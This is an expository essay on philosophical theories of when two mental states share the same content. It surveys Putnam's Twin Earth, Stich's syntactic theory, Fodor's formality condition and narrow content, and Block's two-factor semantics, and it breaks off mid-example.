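# When Two Mental States Have the Same Content: Minimal and Non-Minimal Theories

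## What it means for two states to share a content

Beliefs, desires, hopes and fears represent the world as being some way, and philosophers call what such a state represents its *content*. The term is loose, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Narrow Mental Content* treats it as a rough synonym of "meaning". People often compare contents, as when they say that two voters want the same thing or that a pupil has finally understood what her teacher meant. Neuroscientists say that activity in two brains represents the same face, and researchers who study artificial neural networks make similar claims about vectors in two models. Philosophers disagree about what must be alike for such claims to be true. Some think it is enough that the two states work alike inside their owners, while others add that the states must be about the same things, be accompanied by similar beliefs,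 or have a common past.

Suppose that Ana, who speaks Portuguese, and Tom, who speaks English, both believe that water is wet. Each has some physical state that stores the belief, presumably a pattern in the connections or firing of neurons. That state is the *vehicle*, and nobody expects Ana's to match Tom's cell for cell. Both vehicles carry the same content, which English speakers usually give with a that-clause, here "that water is wet". Believing is one of several *attitudes* a person can take to a content. If a farmer hopes that it will rain on Saturday and a bride fears that it will, they have different attitudes to the same content. Philosophers call such states "propositional attitudes", where a proposition is whatever a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", two sentences that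 express the same proposition.

### Inner representations and their types

When we talk about vehicles, we assume that something in the head carries the content. The *representational theory of mind* is the view that thinking consists of processes that operate on inner states with content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Mental Representation* traces this view back at least to Aristotle. On this view, believing that Elvis is dead means standing in a certain relation to an inner representation with that content, and regretting that he is dead means standing in a different relation to the same representation.

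The American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the modern version its best-known form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* sets out as two theses. The first is that a person believes that p if and only if she has a mental representation that means that p and plays the role of a belief, serving as a premise in her reasoning and combining with her desires to produce action. The thesis treats desires and intentions the same way, but with different roles. The second thesis is that thought processes are causal sequences of such representations. When someone works out that Moby Dick is a mammal, for example, a representation meaning that whales are mammals and another meaning that Moby Dick is a whale together cause a representation of the conclusion. Fodor restricted the first thesis to beliefs that play some causal role, because most people believe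 that there are no elephants on Jupiter without ever having stored a representation that means this.

Fodor used the name "representational theory of mind" for his two theses together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* recommend a wider usage that covers any view that posits mental representations, even if only in perception. The approach is still current. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, describe a computational version on which much of cognition consists of formal computations over mental representations.

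Some philosophers want no part of it. Dispositionalists count a creature as a believer on the strength of what it does and would do, so an alien who practised tax law and followed American football would believe much of what its human colleagues believe, whatever went on inside it. Those who do accept inner representations owe a further account, of when a representation in one head is of the same type as a representation in another. A *type* here is a repeatable kind and a *token* is one instance of it, as the word "water" may have five tokens on a page. The missing account has to fill in a schema, where e and e\* are two mental events:

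e and e\* are tokens of the same type if and only if R(e, e\*).

No current proponent of a language of thought defends the obvious candidate for R, sameness of neural kind. Most of them accept that physically very different systems could be in the same mental state. The most popular proposal is sameness of functional role, meaning the part a state plays in mental processing. Another proposal is that what a symbol denotes helps determine its type. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no proposal is widely accepted.

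The English word "cat" could have meant dogs if the conventions of English had been different, and most contemporary defenders of a language of thought say the same of the inner symbol for cats. Inner symbols can therefore be grouped in two ways that are easy to confuse: by *syntactic type*, which is the formal role they play in processing, whatever they are about, or by content. Whether two symbols of the same syntactic type must have the same content, within one person or between two, is a substantive question, and much of the dispute between minimal and non-minimal theories depends on the answer.

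### What sameness of content is for

A major reason for wanting a relation of sameness of content is that it helps explain behaviour. Mary walks to the refrigerator because she wants orange juice and believes that there is some inside. This explanation rests on a rough law about anyone with that desire and that belief, and the law applies to a stranger in another city only if there is a sense in which the stranger believes what Mary believes. Fodor and the philosopher Fred Dretske regard such everyday generalisations as highly successful and indispensable. Paul Churchland thinks they are false, and compares the everyday theory of mind to alchemy. If he is right, psychology will have to find its laws elsewhere, and this reason for wanting sameness of content will no longer hold.

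Agreement and disagreement also depend on shared content. If one person affirms that a bridge is safe and another denies it, they disagree only if what the one affirms is what the other denies. Similarly, a speaker who tells a friend that the bridge is safe communicates successfully when the friend grasps the thought the speaker meant to convey. Many philosophers therefore want any account of inner representations to allow people to share attitudes, at least in principle.

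Reasoning within a single mind also requires sameness of content. The inference about Moby Dick is valid because the same concept of a whale occurs in both premises. Suppose Ann is sitting beside a river, and a thinker reasons from "Ann is sitting on the bank" and "the bank is a financial institution" to the conclusion that she is sitting on a financial institution. The reasoning fails because "bank" expresses a different concept in each premise, even though the word is the same.

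Finally, scientists label vehicles by their content. A neuroscientist may label patterns of activity in two people's brains as representations of a face, and an engineer may give features in two language models the same label. Sharing a label implies that the states have the same content, but there is no settled theory for checking whether they do. Shea observes in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that there is still no widely accepted account of how mental representations get their meaning, even though new methods show in great detail how the brain computes with them.

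A single relation may not serve all these purposes. Valid inference requires a symbol to recur within one person's mind, which could happen even if nobody else had a symbol like it, whereas communication requires a match between different people's minds.

### Twin Earth

The thought experiment that divides the field comes from Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). Putnam argues against the idea that a speaker's psychological state determines a term's *extension*, the set of things the term is true of.

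Putnam supposes that somewhere in the galaxy there is a planet, Twin Earth, almost exactly like Earth. Many of its inhabitants speak English, and a reader may even imagine having an identical copy there. The one difference is that the liquid the inhabitants call "water" is a different substance from H2O, with a long and complicated formula that Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell the two apart. XYZ tastes like water, quenches thirst, fills Twin Earth's lakes and oceans, and falls as rain. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" has the same meaning on both planets, but after doing the chemistry they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ.

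Putnam then sets the case in 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry. Oscar is a typical English speaker on Earth, and Twin Oscar is his counterpart. They have the same beliefs about the stuff each calls "water", and may have exactly the same feelings and interior monologue. Yet Oscar's word applies to H2O and Twin Oscar's to XYZ, just as their successors' words would two centuries later. So a speaker's psychological state alone does not fix the extension of his words.

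A critic may object that in 1750 the word "water" applied to anything with the right look and taste, and so to both H2O and XYZ. Putnam replies by describing how people introduce such words. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means to pick out whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, presuming that it is also the same liquid as most of what the community calls "water". Finding out what counts as the same liquid may take a great deal of investigation. An English speaker of 1750 who called a sample of XYZ "water" would have been mistaken about the sample, and later chemistry corrected the mistake without changing the word's meaning. The reply depends on water being a natural kind, a kind whose members share an underlying nature. If the stuff in Earth's lakes had turned out to be a mixture of unrelated chemicals, the word would probably have applied to anything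 with the right surface properties, including XYZ.

Other examples do not require everyone on a planet to be ignorant of the relevant difference. Suppose that on Twin Earth pans are made of molybdenum, which is called "aluminium" there, while aluminium is called "molybdenum". Metallurgists on either planet could easily tell the two metals apart. Ordinary speakers could not, but their word "aluminium" would still have a different extension on each planet. Putnam also says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and has exactly the same concept of both, yet his word "elm" applies only to elms. He concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

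Pitt (2020), in *Notes to Mental Representation*, points out that Putnam's own argument concerned words, and that he described the twins as psychological duplicates. Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge extended it to thoughts. Twin Oscar has never seen, handled or heard of water, so it is hard to see how he could have beliefs about it. Oscar believes that water is wet; Twin Oscar has a belief that plays the same part in his life but is about XYZ. The story is flawed because human bodies are mostly water, so an exact duplicate of Oscar would have to contain a good deal of H2O. The examples with metals and trees avoid this problem, but philosophers still use the water version, largely out of habit.

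The case motivates a distinction between narrow and wide content. A property is *intrinsic* to a thing if it does not depend on the thing's surroundings, so a penny's shape is intrinsic to it but its being in someone's pocket is not. *Narrow content* is content that a subject's intrinsic properties fix completely, so exact duplicates must share it. *Wide content* (also called "broad") depends partly on the subject's surroundings, community or past. If McGinn and Burge are right, the content that water is wet is wide. Burge argued that content depends on the subject's community as well as on the chemistry of the surroundings. A man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh has a false belief, since arthritis is a disease of the joints. An exact duplicate of him in a community that used the word for rheumatic ailments generally would have a different belief, possibly a true one.

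Philosophers disagree about what these cases show. Burge and others take nearly all content to be wide. Gabriel Segal and a few others deny that the cases establish any wide content. A third group takes a middle position, holding that many beliefs have both a wide content and a narrow one. There is a separate literature on what narrow content might be if ordinary content is wide.

### Minimal and non-minimal theories

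Oscar and his twin are alike in some ways and unlike in others, and a theory of sameness of content has to settle which ways count. Stich (1983), in *A Content Theory of Belief*, distinguished three features that, on his account, people weigh according to context when they attribute beliefs:

- *Causal-pattern similarity* is likeness in how two states would interact with stimuli, with other mental states and with behaviour.
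- *Ideological similarity* is likeness in the networks of belief that actually surround two states.
- *Reference similarity* is likeness in the things, kinds or properties that two states are about.

Stich treated the causal history of a word or concept as one of the factors that fix its reference. History deserves separate treatment because philosophers such as Dretske and Ruth Millikan explain representation by the functions of inner systems, and on many accounts those functions come from past selection or learning. Two states have *historical similarity* if they descend from the same source or have functions acquired through the same kind of past selection or learning.

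On a *minimal theory*, two states have the same content, or count as the same for the purposes of psychology, if they are similar enough in causal role or syntax. The phrase about psychology is there to include philosophers who want psychology to classify states by syntax rather than content. A *non-minimal theory* also requires shared reference, similar surrounding beliefs or a shared history. Oscar and Twin Oscar are in the same state on a minimal theory, but in different states on a theory that requires shared reference.

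"Minimal" and "non-minimal" are labels of convenience, not standard terms. Stich's *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?* lists causal co-variation, teleological, functional role, single-factor and multiple-factor, and narrow and wide theories. Minimal theories overlap with narrow ones, because what a state would do, given certain stimuli at the body's surface and certain other mental states, depends on what is inside the subject. (Some functional role theorists let the roles extend to objects in the outside world. Their theories bring in reference and so count as non-minimal.) But a theory can be narrow without being minimal, since a person's other beliefs are also inside the head.

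An example from Stich's *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* (1983) shows how little a person's other beliefs matter on a minimal theory. Stich believes that all men are mortal, and this belief once combined with his belief that Socrates was a man to produce the conclusion that Socrates was mortal. Otto also believes that all men are mortal, but he has never heard of Socrates, so his belief has never led him to that conclusion. A defender of the causal account will not count this as a difference in type, because the account compares the beliefs' potential interactions, and Otto's belief *would* yield the conclusion if he came to believe that Socrates was a man.

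A person's other beliefs seem much more relevant in the case of Mrs T, a woman who had worked for Stich's family. She was deeply shocked by the assassination of President McKinley in 1901 and often talked about it in later life. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Near the end she would still answer that McKinley was assassinated, but she could not say what an assassination was, whether McKinley was alive or dead, or what dying is. Stich supposes, for the sake of argument, that she had lost only memories and could still reason as well as before. Her remaining state would then have kept all its causal potential, because it would interact with the lost beliefs as it always had if they were restored. By the causal standard she still believed that McKinley was assassinated, but nearly everyone Stich asked said that she did not.

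If Mrs T lost the belief, she could have lost it without any change outside her. McKinley was the same man, and her use of his name had the same origin as before. An exact duplicate of her in those last weeks would have had the same isolated state with the same gaps around it. A philosopher who says that she lost the belief because too little of the surrounding network survived has a non-minimal theory, but he can still hold that content is narrow, provided that he compares the surrounding beliefs without appeal to what they refer to.

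## Sameness of causal role or syntax

Nearly everyone Stich asked about Mrs T judged her by more than the causal powers of her remaining state. Psychologists may still have good reason to classify states by causal powers alone, because they want to explain what people do, and whatever moves a person's hand or tongue must work through states inside her at the time. Stich (1978), in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, describes a man called Jones whose answer to an exam question is explained by his belief that there is no greatest prime number. Jones may know this, or he may have only a true belief because the person who told him was guessing. He would give the same answer either way, so a psychologist explaining it needs to mention his belief but can ignore whether it amounts to knowledge.

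The same reasoning seems to apply to reference. Fodor (1980), in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, uses the example of Oedipus, who wants to marry Jocasta. She is his mother, but he courts her because he thinks of her as Jocasta, and he would behave differently if he thought of her as his mother. Thoughts about different people can also lead to the same behaviour. If Sam and Misha each believe that he himself is ill, their beliefs are about different men, and one may be true while the other is false, yet we expect both men to do much the same things. The second example is more awkward for non-minimal theories, because most of them require shared reference as well as similar roles.

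### The narrow causal account

In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stich states a minimal theory for beliefs, assuming that they are sentence-like tokens in the head. On this *narrow causal account*, two tokens belong to the same type if they have the same, or similar, potential interactions with stimuli, other mental states and behaviour. This gives a candidate for the relation R in the schema for typing mental events. A token's appearance is irrelevant, which Stich illustrates by imagining that everyone has a tiny screen in the head on which beliefs appear as English sentences. Even if Otto's screen showed "All men are mortal", he would believe that all men are mortal only if the token interacted with other states in the right way.

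The word "potential" matters because no two people have the same stock of beliefs. If actual interactions counted, Otto's ignorance of Socrates would be enough to give him and Stich different beliefs about mortality. People would hardly ever share a belief, and a person's old beliefs might change their type whenever she learned something relevant. Counting actual interactions would also undermine laws of reasoning, such as a law that people who believe that all men are mortal, and then learn that Socrates was a man, tend to conclude that he was mortal. For this law to explain anything, their first belief must be the same state before and after they acquire the second. The causal account allows this because a belief can have the potential for an interaction before the interaction occurs, as sugar is soluble before it dissolves.

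To apply the account, we must ask what would happen if Otto acquired the belief that Socrates was a man, so we must also identify which of Otto's possible states would be that belief. We can identify it only by its causal role, which involves further states. A theorist can avoid a circle by assigning types to the whole system at once, as the rules of chess define all the pieces together. Some critics reply that each state's type then still depends on the rest of the system, which is the dependence that the appeal to potential interactions was meant to remove.

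### Fodor's formality condition

Fodor reached a similar way of classifying states by thinking about computers. In his 1980 paper, he distinguishes the representational theory of mind from a stronger *computational theory*, on which mental processes are both symbolic and formal. They are symbolic because they operate on representations, and formal because they respond only to the non-semantic properties of those representations. The second requirement, the *formality condition*, bars mental processes from responding to truth, reference or meaning as such. Fodor admits that he cannot give a complete list of semantic properties, and he leaves "formal" as an intuitive notion, on which a formal operation applies to a symbol because of something like its shape.

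Fodor illustrates the condition with a program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. The program seemed to arrange blocks on request, report where they were and discuss its plans more or less in English. There were no blocks, but Winograd had set up the computer's memory as it would have been if there had been blocks to perceive and move. If we credit the machine with beliefs about blocks, all of them were false, but this made no difference to how it processed them. Fodor thinks the same holds for people if their senses work by writing symbols into a kind of memory. Their thinking then depends on which symbols the senses write, and would go the same way if a demon had written them. He uses Putnam's phrase *methodological solipsism* for the strategy of studying mental processes without asking how they relate to the world outside.

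The condition has a consequence for sameness of content. If two thoughts involve the same attitude, they can differ in content only if their representations differ in form:

content(x) ≠ content(y) → form(x) ≠ form(y)

Two states with the same form must then have the same content, but states with the same content could differ in form. For example, when one person thinks "I'm sick" and a friend looking at him thinks "he's sick", there is a good sense in which they think the same thing.

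Fodor saw that the principle fails for content as people ordinarily understand it. Suppose that two lakes are both called Lake Erie, and that two people each think "Lake Erie is wet", one about each lake. Their representations may have the same form, but most people would hesitate to call this the same thought. Fodor therefore kept two classifications, a partly semantic one that fits our ordinary judgements about who thinks the same thing, and a purely formal one for explaining why Sam and Misha behave alike. He wrote that classifying states by content may be compatible with the formality condition "plus or minus a bit". The bit includes all the cases in which two people's words or thoughts have the same form but refer to different things, so it matters a good deal whether psychology can ignore them.

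Fodor also argued that a psychology of reference is out of reach in practice. It would need laws connecting thoughts with the things they are about, and those laws would have to describe the things in scientifically useful terms. A law about salt would describe it as sodium chloride, not as what Granny likes with her herring. Psychologists would therefore have to wait until all the other sciences were complete. This argument is weaker than the one about behaviour. People traded and craved salt long before they knew its formula, and an investigator could have learned a lot about how they dealt with it from rough descriptions. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that we lack a science of reference. It leaves open whether two thoughts must share a reference to have the same content.

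### The autonomy argument

Stich's 1978 paper turns the point about Jones and his exam into a general argument against using ordinary beliefs in psychological theory. The argument has three premises:

1. The properties that explain behaviour in psychology are properties that a person shares with any exact physical duplicate.
2. If one person's belief is true and another's is false, the two beliefs are of different types.
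3. Physical duplicates can have corresponding beliefs of which one is true and the other false.

It follows that many properties of the form *believing that p* cannot play a part in explanatory psychology.

The first premise is the *principle of psychological autonomy*, which says that a person's explanatory psychological properties *supervene* on her current, internal physical properties. That is, the psychological properties cannot differ unless the physical ones do. The word "current" excludes her history, and "internal" excludes her relations to things around her. Stich supports the principle by pointing to the success of theories that respect it, and adds that every psychologist he had asked thought it obviously true. This is thin support for a premise on which so much of the argument depends, and he later acknowledged that he had offered little because he took the principle to be obvious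 and widely shared. Several critics, including Burge, have denied that psychology studies only states that duplicates share.

Stich defends the third premise with three cases. He has tasted a bottle of Château d'Yquem 1962, and believes that he has. An exact replica of him made a moment ago would say the same if asked, but would be wrong, because it has never tasted any wine. In the second case, someone freezes Stich, stores him in Iceland and thaws him a century or two later. His brain is unchanged, but he now falsely believes that it is the twentieth century and that there are strawberry farms nearby. In the last case, an ancestor of Stich's hears in 1700 that lizards dissolve in water and believes it, while his twin on Twin Earth hears and believes a story that sounds the same. No lizards dissolve in H2O, but some dissolve in XYZ, so the ancestor's belief is false and the twin's is true.

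The second premise is less secure than it looks. If Jones and Smith each believe that they will win the next presidential election, we would naturally say they have the same belief, even though they cannot both be right. Stich grants this in an appendix and says that intuition cannot support the premise. He bases it instead on theories that treat belief as a relation to something abstract, such as a proposition, which is true or false depending on how the world is. Anyone who rejects those theories can reject the premise. The wine and strawberry farm examples are rather like that of the two candidates, since they depend on words such as "I" and "now" that pick out different people and times on different occasions. The lizard example is stronger, at least for readers who accept Putnam's view that "water" refers to different liquids on the two planets.

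An obvious response is that ordinary beliefs are hybrids. On this view, the ancestor and his twin share an inner belief that explains what they do, and each also stands in some relation to the liquid around him. Stich accepts that some analysis of this kind must be possible, but doubts that the shared inner part is a belief. In his examples, what the duplicates share does not determine which person, place or substance either is thinking about, or therefore whether either is right. He concludes that the shared part represents nothing. Philosophers who disagree have to describe a kind of content that does not depend on these outside relations.

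The argument from autonomy rules out classifying states in psychology by their history or reference. It doesn't rule out classifying them by the surrounding beliefs, which duplicates share, so it doesn't favour a minimal theory over rivals that take those beliefs into account. A minimal theory needs a further reason to ignore them, and the best candidate is the point about laws of reasoning and people like Otto.

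### The syntactic theory of mind

If what duplicates share has no truth value or reference, psychologists need another way to describe it. They cannot just describe neurons, because two people who reason alike may have differently organised brains. Stich proposed the *syntactic theory of mind* as a solution in his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, and he quotes and clarifies the proposal in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, an essay in his *Collected Papers* (2011). On this view, a theorist first specifies abstract formulas and the rules for building them. For each person the theory covers, she then proposes a mapping from types of brain state to formulas. She uses the formal relations between the formulas to state laws about what causes what in the brain. If the theory is correct, the causal relations between brain states mirror the formal relations between formulas.

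A small example uses three letters (p, q and r), an arrow for "if … then", and one rule: from (X → Y) and X, derive Y. The corresponding psychological law is that a person in the states that map to (X → Y) and X tends to enter the state that maps to Y. In the table, labels beginning with A stand for types of neural activity in Ana, and those beginning with T for types in Tom.

| Formula | State in Ana | State in Tom |
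|---|---|---|
| (p → q) | A1 | T7 |
| p | A2 | T3 |
| q | A3 | T9 |
| (q → r) | A4 | T1 |
| r | A5 | T4 |

The law predicts that A1 and A2 will together cause A3, and that T7 and T3 will together cause T9. This alone would be a poor reason to map A3 to q, since any two causes with a joint effect could be described the same way. A better reason, shown in the fourth row, is that A3 and A4 together cause A5, so the state that concludes one inference serves as a premise in the next. If A2 and A4 occur without the others, the rule predicts no new state, because p does not match the left-hand side of (q → r). A realistic theory would have a vast number of formulas, many of them sharing parts, and the mapping would have to predict the effects of all the combinations.

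Syntactic types are relational, meaning that a state belongs to one because of how it interacts with other things. Nothing about A3 on its own makes it a token of q. Tom might have a physically identical pattern of firing that maps to r because of how it interacts with his other states. Stich credits the philosopher Michael Devitt with pointing out how easily people miss this when they picture beliefs as sentences in a box, with syntax that one could read off by looking. The word "form" encourages the same mistake. Kuczynski (2006), in *Two Concepts of "Form" and the So-Called Computational Theory of Mind*, observes that it can refer either to syntax or to physical shape, and argues that the computational theory fails on both readings.

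Inference alone may not separate states that ought to count as different. Ana's p and q might concern rain and wet streets, and Tom's snow and closed schools, yet both sets of states could form the same pattern of inferences. Stich therefore wanted a state's syntactic type to depend also on its connections with stimuli and behaviour, a standard he called "fat" syntax. With this addition, the syntactic theory uses much the same test for sameness of type as the narrow causal account.

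### No syntax without semantics

Crane (1990), in *The Language of Thought*, argues that if inner states have a syntax, they must also have meanings. Brain states have many properties that one can describe without mentioning meaning, such as chemical ones, and most of these are not syntactic, so a theorist must say which ones are. Fodor can answer that the syntactic properties are those that enable meaningful symbols to take part in inference and produce intentional action. Stich cannot give that answer, and Crane objects to both of the alternatives open to him.

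A syntactic theory can follow everyday psychology but leave out the content. In Crane's example, Alf eats an egg because he believes that eggs are wholesome and that this is an egg, and he wants to eat wholesome things. A syntactic theorist can replace Alf's beliefs and desire with "B-states" and "D-states" that map to uninterpreted formulas. Crane grants that we can redescribe any particular explanation in this way, but he doubts that the theory can explain behaviour such as greeting. A man may greet a friend by waving, by saying "hi", by punching him playfully on the arm or by pretending to ignore him. These movements have little in common physically, and Crane thinks they are all greetings because states with some of the same contents cause them. If so, a theory must rely on content to explain greetings rather than just movements.

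The other option is to ignore everyday psychology and adopt whatever set of rules best predicts people's movements from their sensory input. Crane objects that almost any orderly system would then have a syntax. His example is the railway network of south-east England. Its basic parts are engines and carriages, a "well-formed" train consists of an engine and at least one carriage, and the timetable contains the rules. Being the 16.05 from Cambridge to Liverpool Street would be a syntactic property. Crane regards this as absurd, and concludes that without meaning we cannot distinguish syntax from other kinds of causal structure.

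A syntactic theorist has a good reply to the railway example. In the table, what a state does depends on the parts of its formula. If we change the q in (q → r) to p, the state will, according to the rule, combine with different partners, but adding a carriage to the 16.05 does not send it to another station. We can therefore reserve the word "syntax" for systems in which the same parts recur in many states and make the same kind of difference to what each state does. Stich comes close to this when he says that we are justified in assigning states to syntactic types only if an interesting set of causal interactions matches the formal relations between abstract objects. Crane says that nobody should make a fetish of the word. He wants a way to pick out mental structure that is neither semantic nor merely physiological, and recurring parts with regular effects seem to provide one.

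The problem about greetings is harder to answer. Stich conceded in 1983 that a suitable vocabulary for describing behaviour in terms that apply equally to a person and his duplicate might not exist yet. Until somebody produces one, the syntactic theory explains how one thought leads to another better than it explains how thoughts lead to greetings, promises or insults. Talk is especially awkward for the theory, because people use sentences to say what they think, and Crane points out that linguists already study what sentences mean as well as how they are built.

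Even if Crane is right that inner symbols with a syntax must have some meaning, it does not follow that symbols of the same syntactic type must have the *same* meaning. Oscar's and Twin Oscar's symbols could both be meaningful and have the same role, yet refer to different liquids. Crane does not find the Twin Earth arguments persuasive, but his objection to Stich does not show that they fail.

### Syntax as content, or instead of content

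On one minimal theory, sameness of causal role or syntax constitutes sameness of content, so anyone with a state of the right type thereby believes that water is wet. On the other, which Stich defends, psychology can classify states by syntax and do without content. His formulas have no meanings. He does not offer them as an analysis of what people ordinarily mean by "belief", and in *A Content Theory of Belief* he rejects the narrow causal account as an analysis of that notion.

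The same cases therefore count differently against the two theories. If Mrs T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated, then sameness of causal role is not enough for sameness of belief, and the first theory is wrong. Stich can accept this and add that her syntactic state survived. He can also say that Oscar and his twin have different beliefs but share every state that matters to psychology, and the autonomy argument depends on a claim like this. To refute him, a critic has to find something that psychology must explain but cannot explain without content, which is why the example of greetings matters.

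Stich had a further reason for leaving content out. According to Marras's critical notice of the 1983 book, its main charge is that everyday psychology classifies states in a way that is too vague, and too dependent on context and observer, to suit science. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Stich says that his official thesis concerns which notions a serious scientific psychology should use, and that it does not entail that there are no beliefs or desires. Stich and Ravenscroft likewise divide eliminativism, the more radical view that there are no such states, into four claims, one of which is that everyday psychology is a seriously mistaken theory.

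Fodor wants to keep both content and the formality condition. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, discusses the apparent conflict between them under the heading "Stich's puzzle". Fodor's answer, which Crane endorses, is that psychological laws are stated in terms of content, while the mechanisms that implement them respond only to form. Similarly, we predict a pocket calculator's display by doing the sum, although its circuits respond only to voltages. Fodor's answer requires form and content to correlate, as they do when the same person uses a calculator for the same sums every day. This correlation fails when states of the same form are about different things, as with the two lakes.

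The two theories also differ on what a match between two systems can show. Suppose researchers established that a state in Ana and a state in Tom had the same syntactic type. On Stich's theory, they could expect the two states to behave alike, but they would not yet have reason to say that the states meant the same. To conclude that, they would need the first theory, whose defenders must say what content Oscar and his twin could share when one is thinking about H2O and the other about XYZ.

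## Narrow content, which leaves reference out

The most obvious content for Oscar and Twin Oscar to share is a description. Perhaps each thinks of what he calls "water" as the clear, odourless liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes around here. The description fits H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because "around here" picks out a different region for each man. But the other words in the description may have wide contents too. A twin of Oscar's could live where people use the word "liquid" for very finely ground solids. We could replace "liquid" with another description, but its words may also have wide contents, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that there are enough purely narrow terms to replace all the wide ones.

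Many defenders of narrow content have therefore looked for something other than a paraphrase. They accept the autonomy argument's claim that duplicates are alike in every way that matters to psychology, but think, against Stich, that what duplicates share is a kind of content. Some also appeal to an example of Saul Kripke's that does not involve twins. Pierre, a Frenchman, grows up believing what he expresses as "Londres est jolie". He later moves to London, learns English from his neighbours without translating, and comes to believe what he expresses as "London is not pretty". He never realises that Londres and London are the same city. If only reference counts towards content, his beliefs contradict each other, yet he has made no mistake in reasoning. A natural response is that his two beliefs about the city differ in narrow content.

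### Fodor's function from contexts to wide contents

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor defined narrow content by the job it does. The inner state that Oscar and his twin share has to yield a thought about H2O in one case and about XYZ in the other, so Fodor identified a state's narrow content with a function, in the mathematical sense, from contexts to wide contents. For a state s and a context c, we can write:

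N<sub>s</sub>(c) = the wide content that s has in c

Two states s and s\* have the same narrow content if and only if N<sub>s</sub>(c) = N<sub>s\*</sub>(c) for every context c. The table applies this criterion to Oscar's belief that water is wet and to the same belief held by a chemist who knows what water is made of.

| Where the thinker acquired the belief | Wide content of Oscar's state | Wide content of the chemist's state |
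|---|---|---|
| Earth | that H2O is wet | that H2O is wet |
| Twin Earth | that XYZ is wet | that H2O is wet |

Oscar and his twin share a narrow content because the middle column describes them both. The chemist has the same wide content as Oscar on Earth but a different narrow content. He thinks of water explicitly as H2O, so a duplicate of him on Twin Earth would also be thinking of H2O, and would be wrong about what fills the lakes. Stich, however, considers an expert who can tell two metals apart by sight and touch, and suggests that the state of a duplicate living among the wrong metal would be too anomalous to have any wide content. If he is right, the chemist's function may have no value on Twin Earth, but it still differs from Oscar's.

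What a thought refers to depends on the context in which the thinker acquired it. If a rocket took Oscar to Twin Earth tonight, he would still think about H2O and would mistake the local liquid for it. After many years his thoughts would probably be about XYZ instead, but he would not notice the change. Some philosophers see this as further evidence for narrow content, since Oscar seems able to tell by reflection that some kind of content has stayed the same. Burge replies that a person can know what he is thinking without being able to tell whether he thought the same thing before.

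Fodor's test is easy to apply to duplicates because they are the same inside, so any context affects them in the same way. The test is much harder to apply to Ana and Tom, because we have to imagine each of them in contexts they have never been in. Stich asks what it would take to put him in the context of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and whether he would need her disabilities or her whole biography.

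Fodor must also specify what stays the same when we move a state to a new context, a problem that Block and Robert Stalnaker raised for a closely related proposal. Suppose that Oscar's belief is an inner sentence. If we keep only the sentence's form, we must include contexts in which that form means that dogs have fur. If we keep its wide content, we exclude Twin Earth. If we keep its narrow content, we must already know what that content is, which is what we were trying to find out. We might instead keep everything inside the thinker, but then two people's states will differ in narrow content whenever some context would bring out a difference between their minds. Stich suspects that only duplicates would then share narrow content. If so, Fodor's account explains what Oscar shares with an imaginary twin but not what Ana shares with Tom.

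### Putting narrow content into words

Fodor thought that narrow content bothers people mainly because nobody can say what it is. The content the twins share cannot be that water is wet, because Twin Oscar does not think that, and it cannot be that XYZ is wet, because Oscar does not think that. No English sentence expresses the shared content, because English sentences have wide contents. Fodor called narrow content "radically inexpressible", and proposed that we "sneak up on" it by mentioning a sentence, here "Water is wet", without using it to say what the twins think. If he was right that we can do no better, it is hard to see how psychologists could state laws about narrow contents.

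Stich, who rejects narrow content for other reasons, thinks this problem has an easy solution. We can introduce a new predicate, "believes that [water is wet]", which applies to everyone who believes that water is wet and to all their duplicates. Oscar and his twin both believe that [water is wet]. The new predicate is as clear as "believes that water is wet", and psychologists could use it to state laws in the same way. Valerie Walker made a similar proposal.

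Unlike Fodor's function, the bracketed vocabulary is easy to apply across people. If Ana and Tom both believe that water is wet, they both believe that [water is wet], however much they differ otherwise. But as Curtis Brown objected in 1993, this test gives the same narrow content to every belief with a given wide content. Narrow content then cannot serve some of its intended purposes, because it no longer distinguishes Oscar from the chemist or explains why Pierre is not being irrational.

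Another of Stich's examples, adapted from Putnam's story about aluminium and molybdenum, raises a further difficulty. In one country, southerners have aluminium pots and northerners have molybdenum pots, which they also call "aluminium". Southern Sam and Northern Sam are duplicates who know very little about metals, and each says "Pots are typically made of aluminium". Each Sam's belief has two bracketed contents, [pots are typically made of aluminium] and [pots are typically made of molybdenum]. Stich thinks that a northern expert's belief about pots has only the second. By the same reasoning, a southern expert's belief has only the first. Southern Sam then shares a bracketed content with each expert, but the experts share none with each other. So sharing a bracketed content can't be what makes two beliefs the same type, since two things of the same type as a third must be of the same type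 as each other. Stich's brackets let us talk about narrow content, but they sort beliefs into overlapping groups, and we still need a rule for when two beliefs match.

### Block's two factors

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, developed an account of narrow content that does not start from wide content. On his view, the meaning of a mental representation has two factors. One is its *conceptual role*, the part it plays in reasoning and decision-making between sensory input and behaviour. The other is its relation to the world, including what it refers to. Conceptual role lies inside the head and, like the roles in the narrow causal account of belief, includes potential interactions as well as actual ones (Block 1997, *Semantics, Conceptual Role*).

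On this view, two states have the same narrow content if and only if they have the same conceptual role. To match in both factors, they must also have the same reference. Oscar's and Twin Oscar's thoughts have the same role but different references. Pierre's thoughts of Londres and London refer to the same city, but their roles differ. Block includes in a thought's role only the causal relations that contribute to inference, decision and the like. If thinking about exams gives Tom a headache, the headache is not part of the thought's role.

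The view works best for logical symbols. Suppose that a person has an inner symbol, \*, which she uses as follows:

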